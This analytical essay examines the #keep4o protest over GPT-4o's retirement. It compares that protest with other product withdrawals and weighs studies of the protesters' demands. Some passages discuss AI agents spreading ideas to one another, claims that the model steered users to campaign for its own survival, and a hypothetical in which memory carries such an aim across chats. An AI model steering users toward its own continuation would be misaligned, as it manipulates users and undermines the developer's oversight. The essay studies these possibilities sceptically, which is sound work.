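Text of this kind can spread between AI systems in a laboratory. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) developed ideas that induced AI agents, which are models that act through software tools, to pass them on to other agents. Some ideas spread along a chain of ten agents, and some kept spreading after their original message had disappeared. Harmful ideas spread less well than benign ones, and a short warning in the agents' instructions stopped almost all of them. The researchers call the risk "real but currently limited". Their experiments had no human users, so they can't show that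 a person would pass a persona on. People can also get bored, and the commenter who compared Spiral posts to scripture found them almost unreadable.

Many of the successful messages, whatever idea they were spreading, used the same vocabulary of consciousness, persistence, resonance and mirrors that Lopez described. Douglas's theory can explain the resemblance, since features that help messages spread should recur. So can the objection about shared training text, especially as models from 2026 may have learned the vocabulary from the Spiral posts themselves. Researchers have started collecting material that could help to trace how such vocabulary passes between models through training data. *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026) describes a corpus of 4,536 fairy tales by twelve models, some written under the original instructions for Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot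 in early 2023.

### How much the sceptic has answered

On present evidence, the sceptic has the better argument about recruitment. If current models have no persistent goals, as the sceptic holds, the recruitment claim fails. Those who raise the possibility have also offered little support for it, since Lopez lists a deliberate takeover as one reading but argues for another.

The same premise doesn't rebut the spreading claim, because something without goals can still spread, as chain letters do. The sceptic has to argue instead that Spiral Personas, whatever explains them, were too few to have produced the backlash. Lopez's estimate of their number supports that. So does Lopez's surprising finding that sexual or romantic roleplay didn't predict who would develop a Spiral Persona, which suggests that many of the people mourning companions in August 2025 belonged to a different group. But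 the sceptic also holds that the protests began as a reaction to a company's decision, and that isn't true of everyone who joined in. Some dyads had been campaigning for AI rights since June, two months before OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. The spreading claim could still be true of that minority, though Lopez's evidence is too thin to establish it.

The attachment claim is about ordinary customers, so showing that the protesters were ordinary customers doesn't count against it. The sceptic's explanation relies on the claim, since both sides think people protested because they were losing something they had come to care about. Neither account requires the model to have had a plan. The sceptic concludes that OpenAI had unhappy customers and should have treated them better. Knox and colleagues can accept that and still worry, because a company that had to withdraw a model for harming its users would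 face the same kind of protest, perhaps from the people it had harmed.

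## How people react when other products are discontinued

Examples readily support the sceptic's first premise, that people protest over many kinds of product. The sceptic also needs a baseline, meaning the amount of protest we should expect when a company withdraws a comparable product that has no conversational AI. The baseline is harder to establish, but it matters because a backlash far above it would need a further cause.

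One way to find a baseline is to rank discontinued products by how much they could respond to their users. A soft drink can't respond at all, an online game responds to commands, and a companion app holds a conversation. If replies like GPT-4o's contribute to a protest, people who lose a conversational product should react differently from people who lose a drink.

### Drinks, cereal and television

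On 23 April 1985 Coca-Cola changed the formula of its main drink for the first time in 99 years. It had run taste tests with nearly 200,000 people, who preferred the new version. According to *New Coke*, the company's own history of the episode, calls to its hotline rose from 400 a day to 1,500 a day by June. People filled their basements with the old drink, and a group called Old Cola Drinkers of America claimed to have recruited 100,000 members. The company brought the old formula back on 11 July, after 79 days.

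Many people who called Coca-Cola about New Coke talked about more than taste. In Coca-Cola's *Veteran Employees Remember Infamous 1985 Launch of New Coke* (2015), the manager of consumer affairs recalls going from about a dozen people answering calls and letters to 180. Customers told them about drinking Coke on a first date or at their wedding, and an elderly woman told the executive Don Keough that he had taken away her memories. Coca-Cola now presents the episode as a story about how much people love its drink, so it has a reason to emphasize their affection.

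EBSCO's *Coca-Cola Introduces a New Formula* reports that about 12% of the people who favoured Coke in the company's tests said they would be distressed if they couldn't get it. Executives expected half of these customers to leave and the other half to get used to the new taste. They didn't foresee how angry the most devoted drinkers would be, or that some people who didn't drink Coke would also be upset because they regarded it as a symbol of America. The size of a protest is therefore a poor measure of how attached users were, since it can include people who didn't use the product.

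People use the language of death even about breakfast cereal. In 2018 a company changed a popular cereal in South Africa without telling its customers. Families had eaten it for generations, and many in the Indian community used it to make a snack called chevra, which the new version spoiled. For *Understanding customer grief in brand relationships*, Berndt and Tierney (2026) collected 4,080 comments from eight Facebook forums over eight months. One person wrote "RIP old Brand X" (the researchers hid the real name), and a parent told the company that it had "caused a death in our families". The original recipe was back on sale by 2020.

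Berndt and Tierney sorted the comments into Elisabeth Kübler-Ross's five stages of grief: denial, anger, bargaining, depression and acceptance. These stages fit almost any complaint. The researchers counted "What have you done?" as denial and a request for the old flavour as bargaining, and by that standard a commuter's letter to the council about a cancelled bus would also count as grief. The comments show that people use the language of bereavement when they lose a cereal, but not that anyone felt bereaved. The only accusation of machine-written text in this protest was against the company, whose replies sounded so alike that customers suspected chatbots had written them.

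A discontinued product can also attract something like a religion. Apple stopped making the Newton, an early handheld computer, in 1998, but some owners kept using and repairing it. Muñiz and Schau (2005) found in *Religiosity in the Abandoned Apple Newton Brand Community* that these owners often told stories with supernatural and magical themes, in which the Newton performed miracles, the Newton survived against the odds, or its creator returned. The owners took on this mystical tone even though the Newton never wrote to them, so the mystical tone of the Spiral Persona posts that Lopez found on Reddit doesn't by itself show that a chatbot influenced its users. But the Newton example can't explain why so many Reddit users settled on spirals in particular.

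Television comes closer to companionship, because viewers spend years with the same characters. Cristel Russell and Hope Schau spent more than ten years studying how people responded to the end of series such as *The Sopranos* and *All My Children*. According to *Grieving for Tony Soprano* (2013), a press release about their research, viewers used the language of mourning. Viewers found the loss hardest when the story still seemed to have potential, and easier when it came to a believable end. GPT-4o's users were in the harder position, because conversations with a chatbot don't build to an ending.

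But Russell and Schau also concluded that the main thing viewers lost was the company of other viewers. That doesn't explain the reaction to GPT-4o well, because people mostly talked to it alone. Even users who had nobody to discuss the model with lost the thing they had been talking to.

### What ordinary withdrawals do

Each of these cases was remarkable enough to attract researchers or reporters. In studies of more routine withdrawals, customers reacted less dramatically and were often less unhappy.

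Mao, Luo and Jain (2009), in *Consumer Responses To Brand Elimination*, ran three studies of how people judge a company that drops one of its brands:

- People were more likely to see the removal of a weak brand as an effort to improve, and they thought better of the company as a result.
- An explanation from the company helped when it dropped a strong brand, but it made people think worse of the company when the brand was weak.
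- Loyal customers approved only if the brand was weak, while other customers generally approved whether it was weak or strong.

If ChatGPT's users reacted the same way, most of them would have welcomed GPT-4o's retirement or barely cared, and only the loyal minority, who were angry, would have posted about it. The studies also suggest that OpenAI could have softened the reaction in August 2025 by explaining the decision beforehand, since GPT-4o was a strong brand to its loyal users.

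Companies suffer when a supplier drops a product, even without any emotional attachment to it. *A customer perspective on product eliminations* (Homburg, Fürst and Prigge, 2010) reports a survey of business customers who had lost a product this way. In one case, a rivet manufacturer had relied on a single supplier for its main raw material, a type of steel that the supplier no longer found profitable. The researchers distinguished economic costs, such as finding a substitute, from psychological costs, meaning new doubts about the supplier. Both could be severe and both reduced loyalty, though how the supplier handled the withdrawal made a difference. Customers who could easily buy elsewhere had lower economic costs but were also less loyal afterwards, presumably because they could leave.

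Two studies published together in 2024 also found that customers who were dissatisfied after a discontinuation were less inclined to buy from the company again and more inclined to speak badly of it. The reason for the discontinuation affected their intentions too. The studies measured only intentions, and many people who mean to complain never do.

So a company that withdraws a product usually loses some trust and some business. Organised protest is unusual, and a theory of the GPT-4o backlash has to explain why it happened in that case. One possible reason is that users could converse with the model, but others are the lack of a substitute and the lack of warning, which the rivet manufacturer and the cereal's customers had also faced.

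### Games that vanish when the server does

Coca-Cola's customers had stockpiled bottles, and Apple's Newton handheld computers kept working after Apple discontinued them. An online game stops for everyone when its publisher turns off the servers, just as GPT-4o stopped for everyone in ChatGPT. This makes games a better baseline than drinks, even setting aside how games respond to players.

Players also mourn online games that close. *After All the Time I Put Into This* (2015) follows a social network game through its three-year life. When the company announced the closure, players reflected on how much their effort had been worth to them and found that they owned none of what they had helped to make. *Virtual Pets and the End of the World* (Consalvo and Begy, 2012) examines the closure of an online world whose publisher gave a month's notice. Players used that month to set up forums, where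 they gathered soon after the closure to grieve and plan what to do next. Some GPT-4o users made similar use of their notice in 2026.

The largest loss of this kind came on 24 January 2023, when the Chinese servers of *World of Warcraft* closed after 18 years and shut out millions of players. For *Grieving World of Warcraft's Chinese Server Shutdown* (2024), researchers followed some of them to Taiwanese servers, chat groups and forums. The players grieved for the game's world, their virtual bodies, their years of work, their friends, and the part of their past they associated with playing. Earlier research had described players' attachments to such games as almost indistinguishable from offline ones. The researchers argue that the shutdown exposed a difference, because a company can erase an online world along with everyone in it.

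Some video game players have responded to a shutdown with a political campaign. In April 2024 the publisher Ubisoft shut down *The Crew*, an online racing game, and people who had bought it could no longer play it. The anger led to Stop Killing Games, a campaign to make publishers leave games playable when they end support. Its European petition used an official procedure that requires the European Commission to respond if a million citizens sign, with a minimum number in each of at least seven countries. The European Commission's *14th valid initiative 'Stop Destroying Videogames' submitted to the Commission for examination* (2026) gives the final count as 1,294,188 verified signatures, with the national minimum reached in 24 countries.

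The campaign has drawn attention but has not yet led to a law. In the European Commission's *Commission will engage with industry following European Citizens' Initiative* (2026), officials said they could not propose a legal duty to keep games playable, partly because of publishers' intellectual property rights, but offered talks on a voluntary code of conduct. Techdirt's *Stop Killing Games Pivots To Amending Digital Fairness Act In EU* (2026) reports that campaigners then turned to a consumer law that the EU is still drafting. In the United States, Wilde (2026), in *US lawmaker calls videogame purchases rentals disguised as sales*, reported in October that Representative Ritchie Torres would introduce a bill on game ownership. Accounts of a similar bill in California conflict. Rodriguez-Amat (2026), in *Stop Killing Videogames*, wrote that a Senate committee passed it on 29 June, while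 Carcasole (2026), in *US Bill 'Protect Our Games Act'*, reported a day later that it had failed a Senate vote.

The petition drew about sixty times as many signatures as the one to save GPT-4o, but it covered every game on sale, so some people may have signed because they feared losing a game in future. Still, it shows that customers who lose access to software can organise on a very large scale, over several years, without any software encouraging them. Their central complaint, that buyers should own what they paid for, resembles the most legalistic parts of the #keep4o press release.

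### Pets, robots and companions

Pet Society was a Facebook game in which players dressed, fed and washed a cartoon animal. In 2013 its publisher, Electronic Arts, announced that it would close the game on 14 June, citing a fall in player numbers (*Update on Facebook Titles from Maxis*). A player's petition, *SAVE PET SOCIETY FROM CLOSURE*, objected to the loss of time and real money and drew 18,561 supporters, close to the 21,000 for the GPT-4o petition. Another petition, *EA Games do not close down Pet Society* (2013), warned that the pets would "effectively 'die'" and invited signers to boycott the publisher's other games.

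The animals couldn't converse, but players had cared for them, sometimes for years. When another company closed a similar game, PetVille, a commentator quoted by the business site SmartCompany compared the reaction to the outcry over the death of Sherlock Holmes. He thought attachment to a virtual pet could go deeper, because a player might have raised it from a pup, which no reader had done with Holmes. On this view, people become attached to a product through the care they put into it, even if it gives them little in return.

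Sony's robot dog, AIBO, could move about and react to its owner. Sony stopped selling the original models in 2006 and stopped repairing them in 2014, and owners held funerals for their dogs after the repairs ended. *Abrupt Termination*, by inbetweenminds, cites the technology ethicist Casey Fiesler, who offers these funerals as evidence that people grieved for lost technology before chatbots existed. Sales had ended eight years before repairs did, so the owners seem to have been mourning particular dogs that could no longer be fixed, rather than the end of the product line. The GPT-4o user who mourned Rui had lost an individual in much the same way, though a company can withdraw a model from every user on a single day.

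Companion apps are the closest comparison with GPT-4o. In February 2023 the app Replika removed erotic roleplay. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, recount that users then described their companions as "cold", "hollow" and "lobotomized". The app still ran and the companions still answered to the same names, but users had lost a personality. The researchers use the psychological term "ambiguous loss" for cases like this, in which the lost person or thing is neither fully present nor fully gone.

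Poonsiriwong and colleagues then looked at how people talk about such losses in five Reddit groups for users of AI companions. They found that people who grieved intensely tended to see the companion as strongly human. People who thought a change was reversible kept trying to fix it, and people who had chosen to end the relationship felt more closure. The belief that a change is reversible may help explain why the second GPT-4o campaign was so persistent. OpenAI had reversed its first withdrawal within days, so users had good reason to think it could reverse another.

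Soulmate, another companion app, shut down a few months after Replika's change. Jaime Banks, a professor at Syracuse University, asked 58 users open-ended questions just before or after the shutdown (Banks, 2024). Most described a complex loss that they likened to a death or considered an actual death. They knew they had been talking to an AI, and told Banks in effect that their feelings about the connection were real even if the companion wasn't. According to Syracuse University, a few were only disappointed, while others were deeply distraught.

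The most important finding for the argument over GPT-4o is that users often dealt with the coming loss "in cooperation with companions". None of the earlier products in the series could help plan for their own withdrawal. Most of Banks's respondents coped by saving their companion's persona so that they could recreate it on another platform, which helps the persona survive. This would be steering if the companion had suggested it, but the user's own demand, with some help, if the user had suggested it and the companion had merely agreed. The finding that users and companions cooperated is compatible with both.

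Even if the companions did suggest it, they were directing people to another app and away from a fight with the developer. Banks also recruited volunteers through a forum, so the study probably missed people who had deleted the app without much concern.

### What rises along the series

Cereal customers also use the language of death, so it isn't obviously more common when the discontinued product could talk, but people may mean it more literally. "RIP old Brand X" is a joke with real annoyance behind it, and the Pet Society petition put "die" in quotation marks. Some Soulmate users, by contrast, regarded the shutdown as an actual death, and users held digital funerals for their companions. Owners of AIBO dogs had already held funerals, so people can take the ceremony seriously even when they couldn't converse with the product, but they do seem more likely to think that someone has died when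 it could talk.

Researchers found grief in every case where they looked for it. It is probably deeper the closer a product is to a companion app. The best reason to think so is the link that Poonsiriwong and colleagues found between grief and seeing the companion as human. But that link could run in either direction, since people in distress may describe what they lost in more human terms than they would have a month earlier.

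Organised protest does not rise across the series. The biggest campaign concerns video games, and New Coke's opponents claimed to have recruited nearly five times as many people as have signed the GPT-4o petition. Soulmate's users mostly held farewells and moved their companions elsewhere. Protest seems to depend more on how many customers a product has and whether the company could plausibly reverse its decision. A company that is closing its only product can't be shamed into restoring it, whereas OpenAI was still running GPT-4o for software developers on the day it removed the model from ChatGPT.

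Companion apps produced the most grief, but the pressure came mostly where customers had some leverage over the company. This complicates the claim that AI influence drives the backlash. If attachment to a conversational product readily turned into pressure on its maker, companion apps should have produced the fiercest campaigns.

### Altman's "different and stronger"

Altman's remark about attachment to AI models comes from a longer post that is more cautious than the remark alone. Kellogg's *instead of AGI we got.. gpt-4o withdrawal* reproduces the post, which Altman described as his current thinking and not an official OpenAI position. He concluded that suddenly removing models users depended on in their workflows had been a mistake, a point about reliance as much as affection.

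Some evidence supports the word "different." People could discuss GPT-4o's retirement with GPT-4o, and Soulmate's users could discuss its shutdown with their companions, but no one could do this with a Newton or a Pet Society pet. According to Harvard's description of his work, the psychologist Julian De Freitas also finds evidence that users of AI companions show all four signs psychologists use to identify attachment between people: wanting to stay close to someone, distress at separation, turning to them for comfort, and drawing enough security from them to explore the world. One of the studies behind this had only 14 participants, all Replika users.

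Altman's claim that attachment to AI is "stronger" than attachment to earlier technology is harder to assess. Earlier technology includes *World of Warcraft*, whose players had up to 18 years of work and friendship to lose, and nobody appears to have tested those players and GPT-4o's users for the same signs of attachment. Altman said OpenAI had been tracking the subject closely for about a year, so he may have seen evidence that outsiders haven't, but he published none of it with the post. He was also writing days after the launch of GPT-5, when the most upset users were the easiest to hear.

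Even if he is right, GPT-4o didn't necessarily steer anyone, because customers get angrier about losing a product they love more than its predecessors. But if he is right, a company should expect more trouble from retiring a popular model than soft drink companies have had from discontinuing a drink.

### Why the comparison is weak

The cases in the series are famous because people reacted strongly. Berndt and Tierney chose their cereal as an "extreme exemplar" of customer grief, and New Coke is famous partly because the company gave in. Companies drop products all the time with little public reaction. A baseline made from famous cases will therefore be too high and make almost any backlash look ordinary.

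The products in the series also differ in other ways. Companion apps and online games disappear at once, while a discontinued cereal has close substitutes and a Newton keeps working. People also spend more hours with a game or companion than with a drink. So if grief does rise along the series, the cause could be conversation, the completeness of the loss or the time people spent, and these few cases aren't enough to tell which.

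There is also no common measure of these reactions. Researchers and reporters have counted calls, comments, signatures and volunteers, and even the calls are uncertain, since some histories of New Coke put the June figure at 8,000 a day instead of 1,500. A count also means little without the number of people it came from. The second Pet Society petition claimed that the game had over eleven million users, which would make one signature on the larger petition for about every 600 users. GPT-4o had about one signature for every forty daily users. If these figures are accurate, GPT-4o's users were about fifteen times as likely to sign.

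The true gap might be much smaller than fifteenfold, or there might be none, because the two user counts measure different things. The eleven million for Pet Society comes from an angry petitioner and probably includes anyone who opened the game in a month. The figure for GPT-4o covers people who chose it on a single day, so it leaves out most of those who used it once a week. Pet Society's supporters also had at least two petitions to choose from, and people could sign a petition for either product without having used it.

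Almost nobody has counted the people who didn't protest. Coca-Cola's 12% figure is a rare exception, but it comes from drinkers predicting their reaction before the change. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that 50 of 500 randomly chosen posts in the Reddit groups they studied discussed the end of a relationship with an AI companion. This is a share of posts rather than users, and some of those posts came from people who had deleted the app themselves.

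The four other ChatGPT models that OpenAI replaced along with GPT-4o are a closer comparison. They could also hold a conversation, and they disappeared just as abruptly. Some people missed o3, but the hashtag and the petition were for GPT-4o, so the ability to converse was not enough to start a movement. GPT-4o had far more users than the others, and many of them valued its warmth. The larger audience would make the protest an ordinary consumer reaction, while the warmth would mean that the model's own replies contributed to it.

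## What the GPT-4o protesters asked for

The GPT-4o protesters wanted OpenAI to keep the model, but they also made many demands that had little to do with its survival. Wu made the largest count of these demands, using 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o from X between August 2025 and March 2026. The posts came from 6,270 accounts and were in 38 languages. Wu left out replies and reposts, wrote rules for sorting the rest, and had GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, apply them.

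About 93% of the posts had enough text to classify, and 48% of those made an explicit demand. Many made more than one. Among the posts with a demand:

- 46% wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them.
- 42% wanted it to keep GPT-4o available or bring it back.
- 21% objected to changes in how the model behaved, such as the routing of sensitive conversations to other models.
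- 20% wanted more control over which model they used.
- 13% objected to portrayals of users as addicted or deluded.
- 12% made broader claims about the rights and welfare of users or of AI.
- 12% wanted a fairer transition, with more notice or a better replacement.

Only 9% of the classified posts asked for GPT-4o and nothing else. The true share is higher, because Wu didn't count the hashtag as a demand, although "keep 4o" plainly is one. A subscriber to any service might make most of the other demands after an unwelcome change. If GPT-4o's replies had steered the campaign towards saving the model, we might expect the posts to focus more on saving it. Their focus on other demands is weak evidence against steering, because a letter that GPT-4o drafted could just as easily complain about OpenAI's lack of accountability. The category for rights and welfare might have been more informative,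 but it combines the welfare of users with that of AI.

In a case file from May 2026, #Keep4o Community (2026) asked OpenAI to sell access to GPT-4o as an add-on to existing subscriptions, with a daily limit on use and no further updates to the model. *Demand OpenAI Preserve Permanent Access to GPT-4o for Paid Subscribers*, a petition with 1,196 signatures, asked for a "Legacy Access" setting. These look like customers' requests, since the people making them were paying or offering to pay. But both would also keep GPT-4o running indefinitely, so we can't tell from the demands alone whether users arrived at them without the model's influence.

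### The reasons they gave

About 40% of the posts Wu classified gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or for opposing what OpenAI had done to it. Most of these gave two reasons, the maximum Wu's rules allowed.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| The style and quality of GPT-4o's replies | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.3% |
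| No adequate replacement | 28.2% |
| Wider public values, such as accessibility | 25.2% |
| Help with work, study or creative projects, and a shared history | 11.4% |

To test the reliability of this sorting, Wu had five AI models and one person sort a sample of 200 posts by reason. The models' agreement on the six main reasons was respectable, ranging from 0.64 to 0.76 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Wu has not yet run the same tests on the demands.

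The campaign's case file reports an earlier sorting of the same 61,846 posts under different rules. A trusted relationship was the most common reason in both versions. But the earlier one found 2,551 posts in which people said no replacement was adequate, and Wu found 6,448. We can therefore be fairly confident about the most common reason, but much less confident about the exact shares.

Lai's smaller study is more reliable on this point because two researchers read and sorted its 1,482 English posts from August 2025. They counted a post only when both agreed. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% expressed what Lai calls "instrumental dependency", and 6% expressed both. Most posts (59%) fit none of the study's ten categories, which is unsurprising for a hashtag full of slogans and short replies to Sam Altman.

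Lai illustrates instrumental dependency with people who had built their work around the model, but only 55 posts, 3.7% of the sample, described gains in productivity, and one described relying on the model for decisions. Nearly all the rest of the 13% must come from "personal relevance", which covers feeling respected, validated and understood. These feelings are closer to attachment than to the loss of a workflow.

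These posts therefore offer little support for Gans's explanation that people were angry because they had to relearn a tool. It may still be true of people who didn't use the hashtag. Someone whose spreadsheet formulas had stopped working would be more likely to complain on a technical forum, or not complain publicly at all.

Attachment also varied by language. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) analysed 150 posts from 8 and 9 August 2025, found by searching for the model's name instead of the hashtag. Over 90% were from X. Attachment appeared in 78% of the 74 Japanese posts and 38% of the 76 English ones. The English posts contained more insults, criticism of the company and jokes. Naito suggests that Japanese users described the change as the loss of a partner because they tend to understand themselves through their relationships.

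A sample of 150 posts can't test that explanation. Naito sorted the posts with help from another AI model and put ambiguous ones in whichever category had the stronger emotional tone, which would raise the number counted as attachment. The English figure is also well above Lai's 27% for the same month, so different search terms and sorting rules may be enough to shift the result by ten points.

If the difference between languages is real, it suggests that some of the attachment came from the users, since both groups were talking to the same model. But GPT-4o might also have written more warmly in Japanese. Naito compared the users' posts and not the model's replies, so the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

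### Lost choice and claims of rights

Lai tested for reactance by checking whether posts that complained about lost choice were more likely to claim rights, using lists of phrases to identify both. Rights language appeared in 27.7% of posts that mentioned a lost choice and 14.9% of other posts, a ratio of 1.85. The data are compatible with a true ratio from 1.28 to 2.68.

Lai concludes that losing a choice encouraged claims about rights but not the language of grief and friendship. The evidence for that contrast is thin. The ratio for grief and friendship was 1.44, with a plausible range from 0.91 to 2.28. That range includes 1, which would mean no link, but it also includes 1.85, the ratio for claims about rights, so the two kinds of language may have risen by similar amounts.

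The 51.6% figure for posts with words such as "forced" amounts to only 16 posts, and some of the overlap may come from the word lists. Lai kept the two lists separate to avoid circularity, but the published examples include "removed without consent" as a sign of lost choice and "consent" as a sign of rights language, so a post containing the longer phrase could count as both.

The lists also missed most of the posts in which human readers saw a mention of lost choice. The lists flagged 83 posts, but the agreement rates Lai reports between the lists and the readers imply that the readers found about 660, including some that only hinted at it. Those posts make up 45% of the sample, well above the share that expressed attachment.

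Nearly half the protesters' posts complained about the way OpenAI had taken GPT-4o away, a complaint that would make sense about any product. This supports the sceptic more than the 51.6% figure does. It doesn't rule out influence, since GPT-4o's replies may have been why the choice mattered to them.

### How many people protested

OpenAI's announcement didn't say how many people its 0.1% figure for daily use of GPT-4o represented, and journalists' estimates differ widely. The Star's *She didn't expect to fall in love with a chatbot* (2026) assumed 100 million weekly users, which gives 100,000 people. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reported ChatGPT's figure of 900 million users, which gives 900,000.

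The larger total is probably closer to the truth because it comes from OpenAI. But PiunikaWeb (2026) took OpenAI's 0.1% to be a share of daily users, and ChatGPT has fewer daily than weekly users, so the real figure is likely in the hundreds of thousands but below 900,000. That figure excludes people who used GPT-4o only occasionally.

Far fewer people protested than used GPT-4o. The main petition had just over 13,000 signatures on 2 February 2026, according to PiunikaWeb, and 21,900 by the middle of the month, according to Government Technology's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?*. That is about 2% of daily users if there were 900,000 of them, or 22% if there were 100,000. Wu's study covered only 6,270 accounts. The campaign claims over a million posts in its case file. This may be consistent with Wu's count, which left out replies, reposts and deleted posts.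 But accounts in Wu's study averaged about ten posts each, so a million posts could come from only about 100,000 people.

Lai's sample came from 381 accounts. More than half of them posted once, while one posted 79 times in nine days. The ten busiest wrote 416 posts, or 28% of the total. Lai found attachment in 402 posts, or 27%, but because a few accounts wrote so many of the posts, this doesn't mean that 27% of protesters expressed attachment. It is even weaker evidence about GPT-4o's users as a whole.

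A small, very active group can show which complaints recur and how strongly some people feel. Most of the 41 mourning users who contacted The Star's reporter saw GPT-4o as a friend or confidante, which fits the reasons in Wu's study. But a group like this can't show how common those feelings were among people who never posted. Its members also read one another's posts, so a phrase or argument may be frequent because it caught on rather than because many people thought of it separately.

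The timing is more informative than the totals. Wu found a burst of posts when OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025, a rapid rise after the company announced the final retirement in late January 2026, and the highest volume around the retirement in February. The main petition gained nearly 9,000 signatures in the weeks after the announcement. The timing of both the posts and the signatures fits people reacting to a company's decisions. It is weak evidence about what shaped those reactions, since users could have discussed each decision with GPT-4o the day they heard about it, as long as the model was still available.

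Discontent in August 2025 extended beyond the hashtag. In *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026) collected 668,000 posts from 20 Reddit forums about AI and used a language model to classify posts about particular systems as positive, negative or neutral. They found a backlash around GPT-5 and a recovery around its successor, GPT-5.1. The negative share of posts about OpenAI had been rising since 2022, from 27% to 46% by late 2025, so part of the discontent predated GPT-5.

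The recovery on Reddit fits OpenAI's statement that complaints about losing GPT-4o had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Posting under #keep4o peaked months later. By then, the people using the hashtag were probably those the newer models had failed to win over, rather than the broader public that had complained in August.

### Whether users missed something real

Protesters rarely discussed moving to another model. Only 2.3% of the posts Wu classified were mainly about alternatives, such as other chatbots or the API. Protesters may have found nothing else good enough, or people who had found something better may have stopped posting under #keep4o.

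The campaign's own survey has the same problem. In *GPT-4o Community Impact Survey*, Duchesne and Xu (2025) analysed 645 responses they gathered in December 2025 through the hashtag and a Reddit forum for complaints about ChatGPT. Among current GPT-4o users with a disability or health condition, 90% had looked for another model to help with it, and 95% of those who looked hadn't found an adequate one. But these figures leave out respondents who had left ChatGPT, about 35% of whom said they left because they found a better alternative.

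Duchesne and Xu acknowledge that their survey sample was self-selected and that they both belong to the campaign. They also told respondents that the answers would support advocacy, which would attract people who wanted to advocate for something. So it is unsurprising that 90% of current GPT-4o users in the survey wanted a binding commitment to keep the model permanently, and that 67% wanted OpenAI to release it for anyone to run. In a follow-up with only 110 respondents, 75% said GPT-4o had improved their connections with other people.

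The survey's boldest claim is that GPT-4o's benefits as an aid were comparable in size to those of antidepressants. Respondents who relied on the model more also reported a larger improvement in their lives, and Duchesne and Xu compared the strength of that link with clinical trial results. But trials assign patients to a drug or a placebo, while these respondents rated their own past from memory, after OpenAI had disrupted their access. Someone who loved GPT-4o would probably rate both their reliance and their improvement highly. The survey shows that these people believed GPT-4o had helped them a great deal, but it can't show how much it had.

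*Empathy Is Not What Changed* tried to measure the loss without asking users. It used 14 scripted, emotionally difficult conversations, each with ten messages from an imaginary user. Their subjects included grief, panic attacks and a lonely retiree who comes to depend on the chatbot. The study ran every conversation five times on each of three models, GPT-4o, the reasoning model o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, which produced 2,100 replies in total. An automated system scored each reply from 1 to 10 on several qualities.

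The average empathy scores were 8.73 for GPT-4o, 8.80 for o4-mini and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini. If the models were equally empathetic, differences at least this large would still appear by chance about one time in nine (p = 0.115). But GPT-5-mini was better than GPT-4o at recognising a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) and somewhat worse at avoiding unsafe advice (9.28 against 9.70). The researchers conclude that users mistook a change in how the models handled risk for a loss of empathy.

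That conclusion is too strong, partly because of how the replies were scored. An AI model scored them, and the researchers had no ratings from human experts to check it against. They cite evidence that such judges can be swayed by apologetic wording. The first author's company also makes the scoring tool. Every model averaged close to 9 out of 10, which left little room for a difference to appear. An automated judge might give the same high mark to a stiff reply and a warm one if both acknowledged the user's feelings.

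GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, also wasn't what most protesters had received in GPT-4o's place. In August 2025 OpenAI moved ChatGPT's users to GPT-5 itself, and by the time GPT-4o was retired most of them were using GPT-5.2. The researchers chose GPT-5-mini because free users could get it, but the people who campaigned hardest were mainly subscribers. A test without the models they complained about can't show that their complaints were mistaken.

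Another problem is that the scripts had the imaginary user send the same next message whatever the model replied. A real person may confide more after a warm reply, which would change the conversation. Ten messages also can't reproduce months of conversation, and the researchers used the API, without ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. The version of GPT-4o they tested may also have differed from the one users knew in the app.

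The researchers suggest that GPT-4o might have felt more empathetic, even if it wasn't, because its empathy scores varied more than GPT-5-mini's and people tend to remember the best moments of an experience rather than its average. But o4-mini's scores varied even more, and no comparable campaign formed to save it. The researchers reply that few people had the chance to bond with o4-mini because it was aimed at software developers. It was also in ChatGPT's menu, though, until OpenAI retired it on the same day as GPT-4o.

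A simpler explanation is that people missed GPT-4o's style. In Wu's study, 31% of the posts that gave a reason mentioned the style or quality of its replies, and OpenAI acknowledged that some subscribers preferred its "conversational style and warmth". The company then gave users controls for adjusting the warmth of newer models, which suggests it thought the difference was real. The empathy test doesn't contradict this, since a reply can recognise someone's distress without being warm.

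Users can miss something real about a model without having been better off with it. One of the scripted conversations involved a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm. In the second and third replies, when the teenager was first describing the problem, GPT-4o averaged 3.6 out of 10 for recognising a crisis, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. These scores come from the same unvalidated judge, so there is little reason to trust the exact numbers, but the gap is far larger than any in the empathy scores. A user in that position might have found GPT-4o comforting and missed it badly when it was gone.

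## Whether a model needs lasting goals to influence its users

If the sceptic's second premise is right and current models have no persistent goals, GPT-4o can't have run a campaign to save itself. The premise gives much weaker support to the claim that its replies can't have pushed users towards saving it, because of what a model does and doesn't carry between conversations.

### What carries over between conversations

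A model's weights, the numbers that developers set during training, stay the same whatever users write. If someone gets GPT-4o to write on Monday that it deserves to survive, its weights are still the same on Tuesday.

The text of the current conversation also shapes each reply, so the model can pursue the same aim throughout a conversation, which may last weeks if the user keeps returning to it. A new chat starts without that text.

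ChatGPT's memory features partly restore continuity between conversations. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) describes short saved notes, such as one recording that a user has a toddler who loves jellyfish. From 10 April 2025 ChatGPT could also draw on all of a paying subscriber's past chats, and free users began getting a lighter version on 3 June. Willison wrote that ChatGPT could now behave as if it recalled earlier conversations, and "as if" is accurate because the model's weights still don't change.

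ChatGPT's saved notes are enough to carry an aim from one conversation to the next. Suppose a user tells GPT-4o in January 2026 that she can't bear to lose it, and it helps her draft a letter to OpenAI. ChatGPT saves a note that she is campaigning to keep the model. A week later she asks for a soup recipe, and the reply ends by asking whether OpenAI has written back. The system has acted on an aim from an earlier conversation, which fits the definition of a persistent goal.

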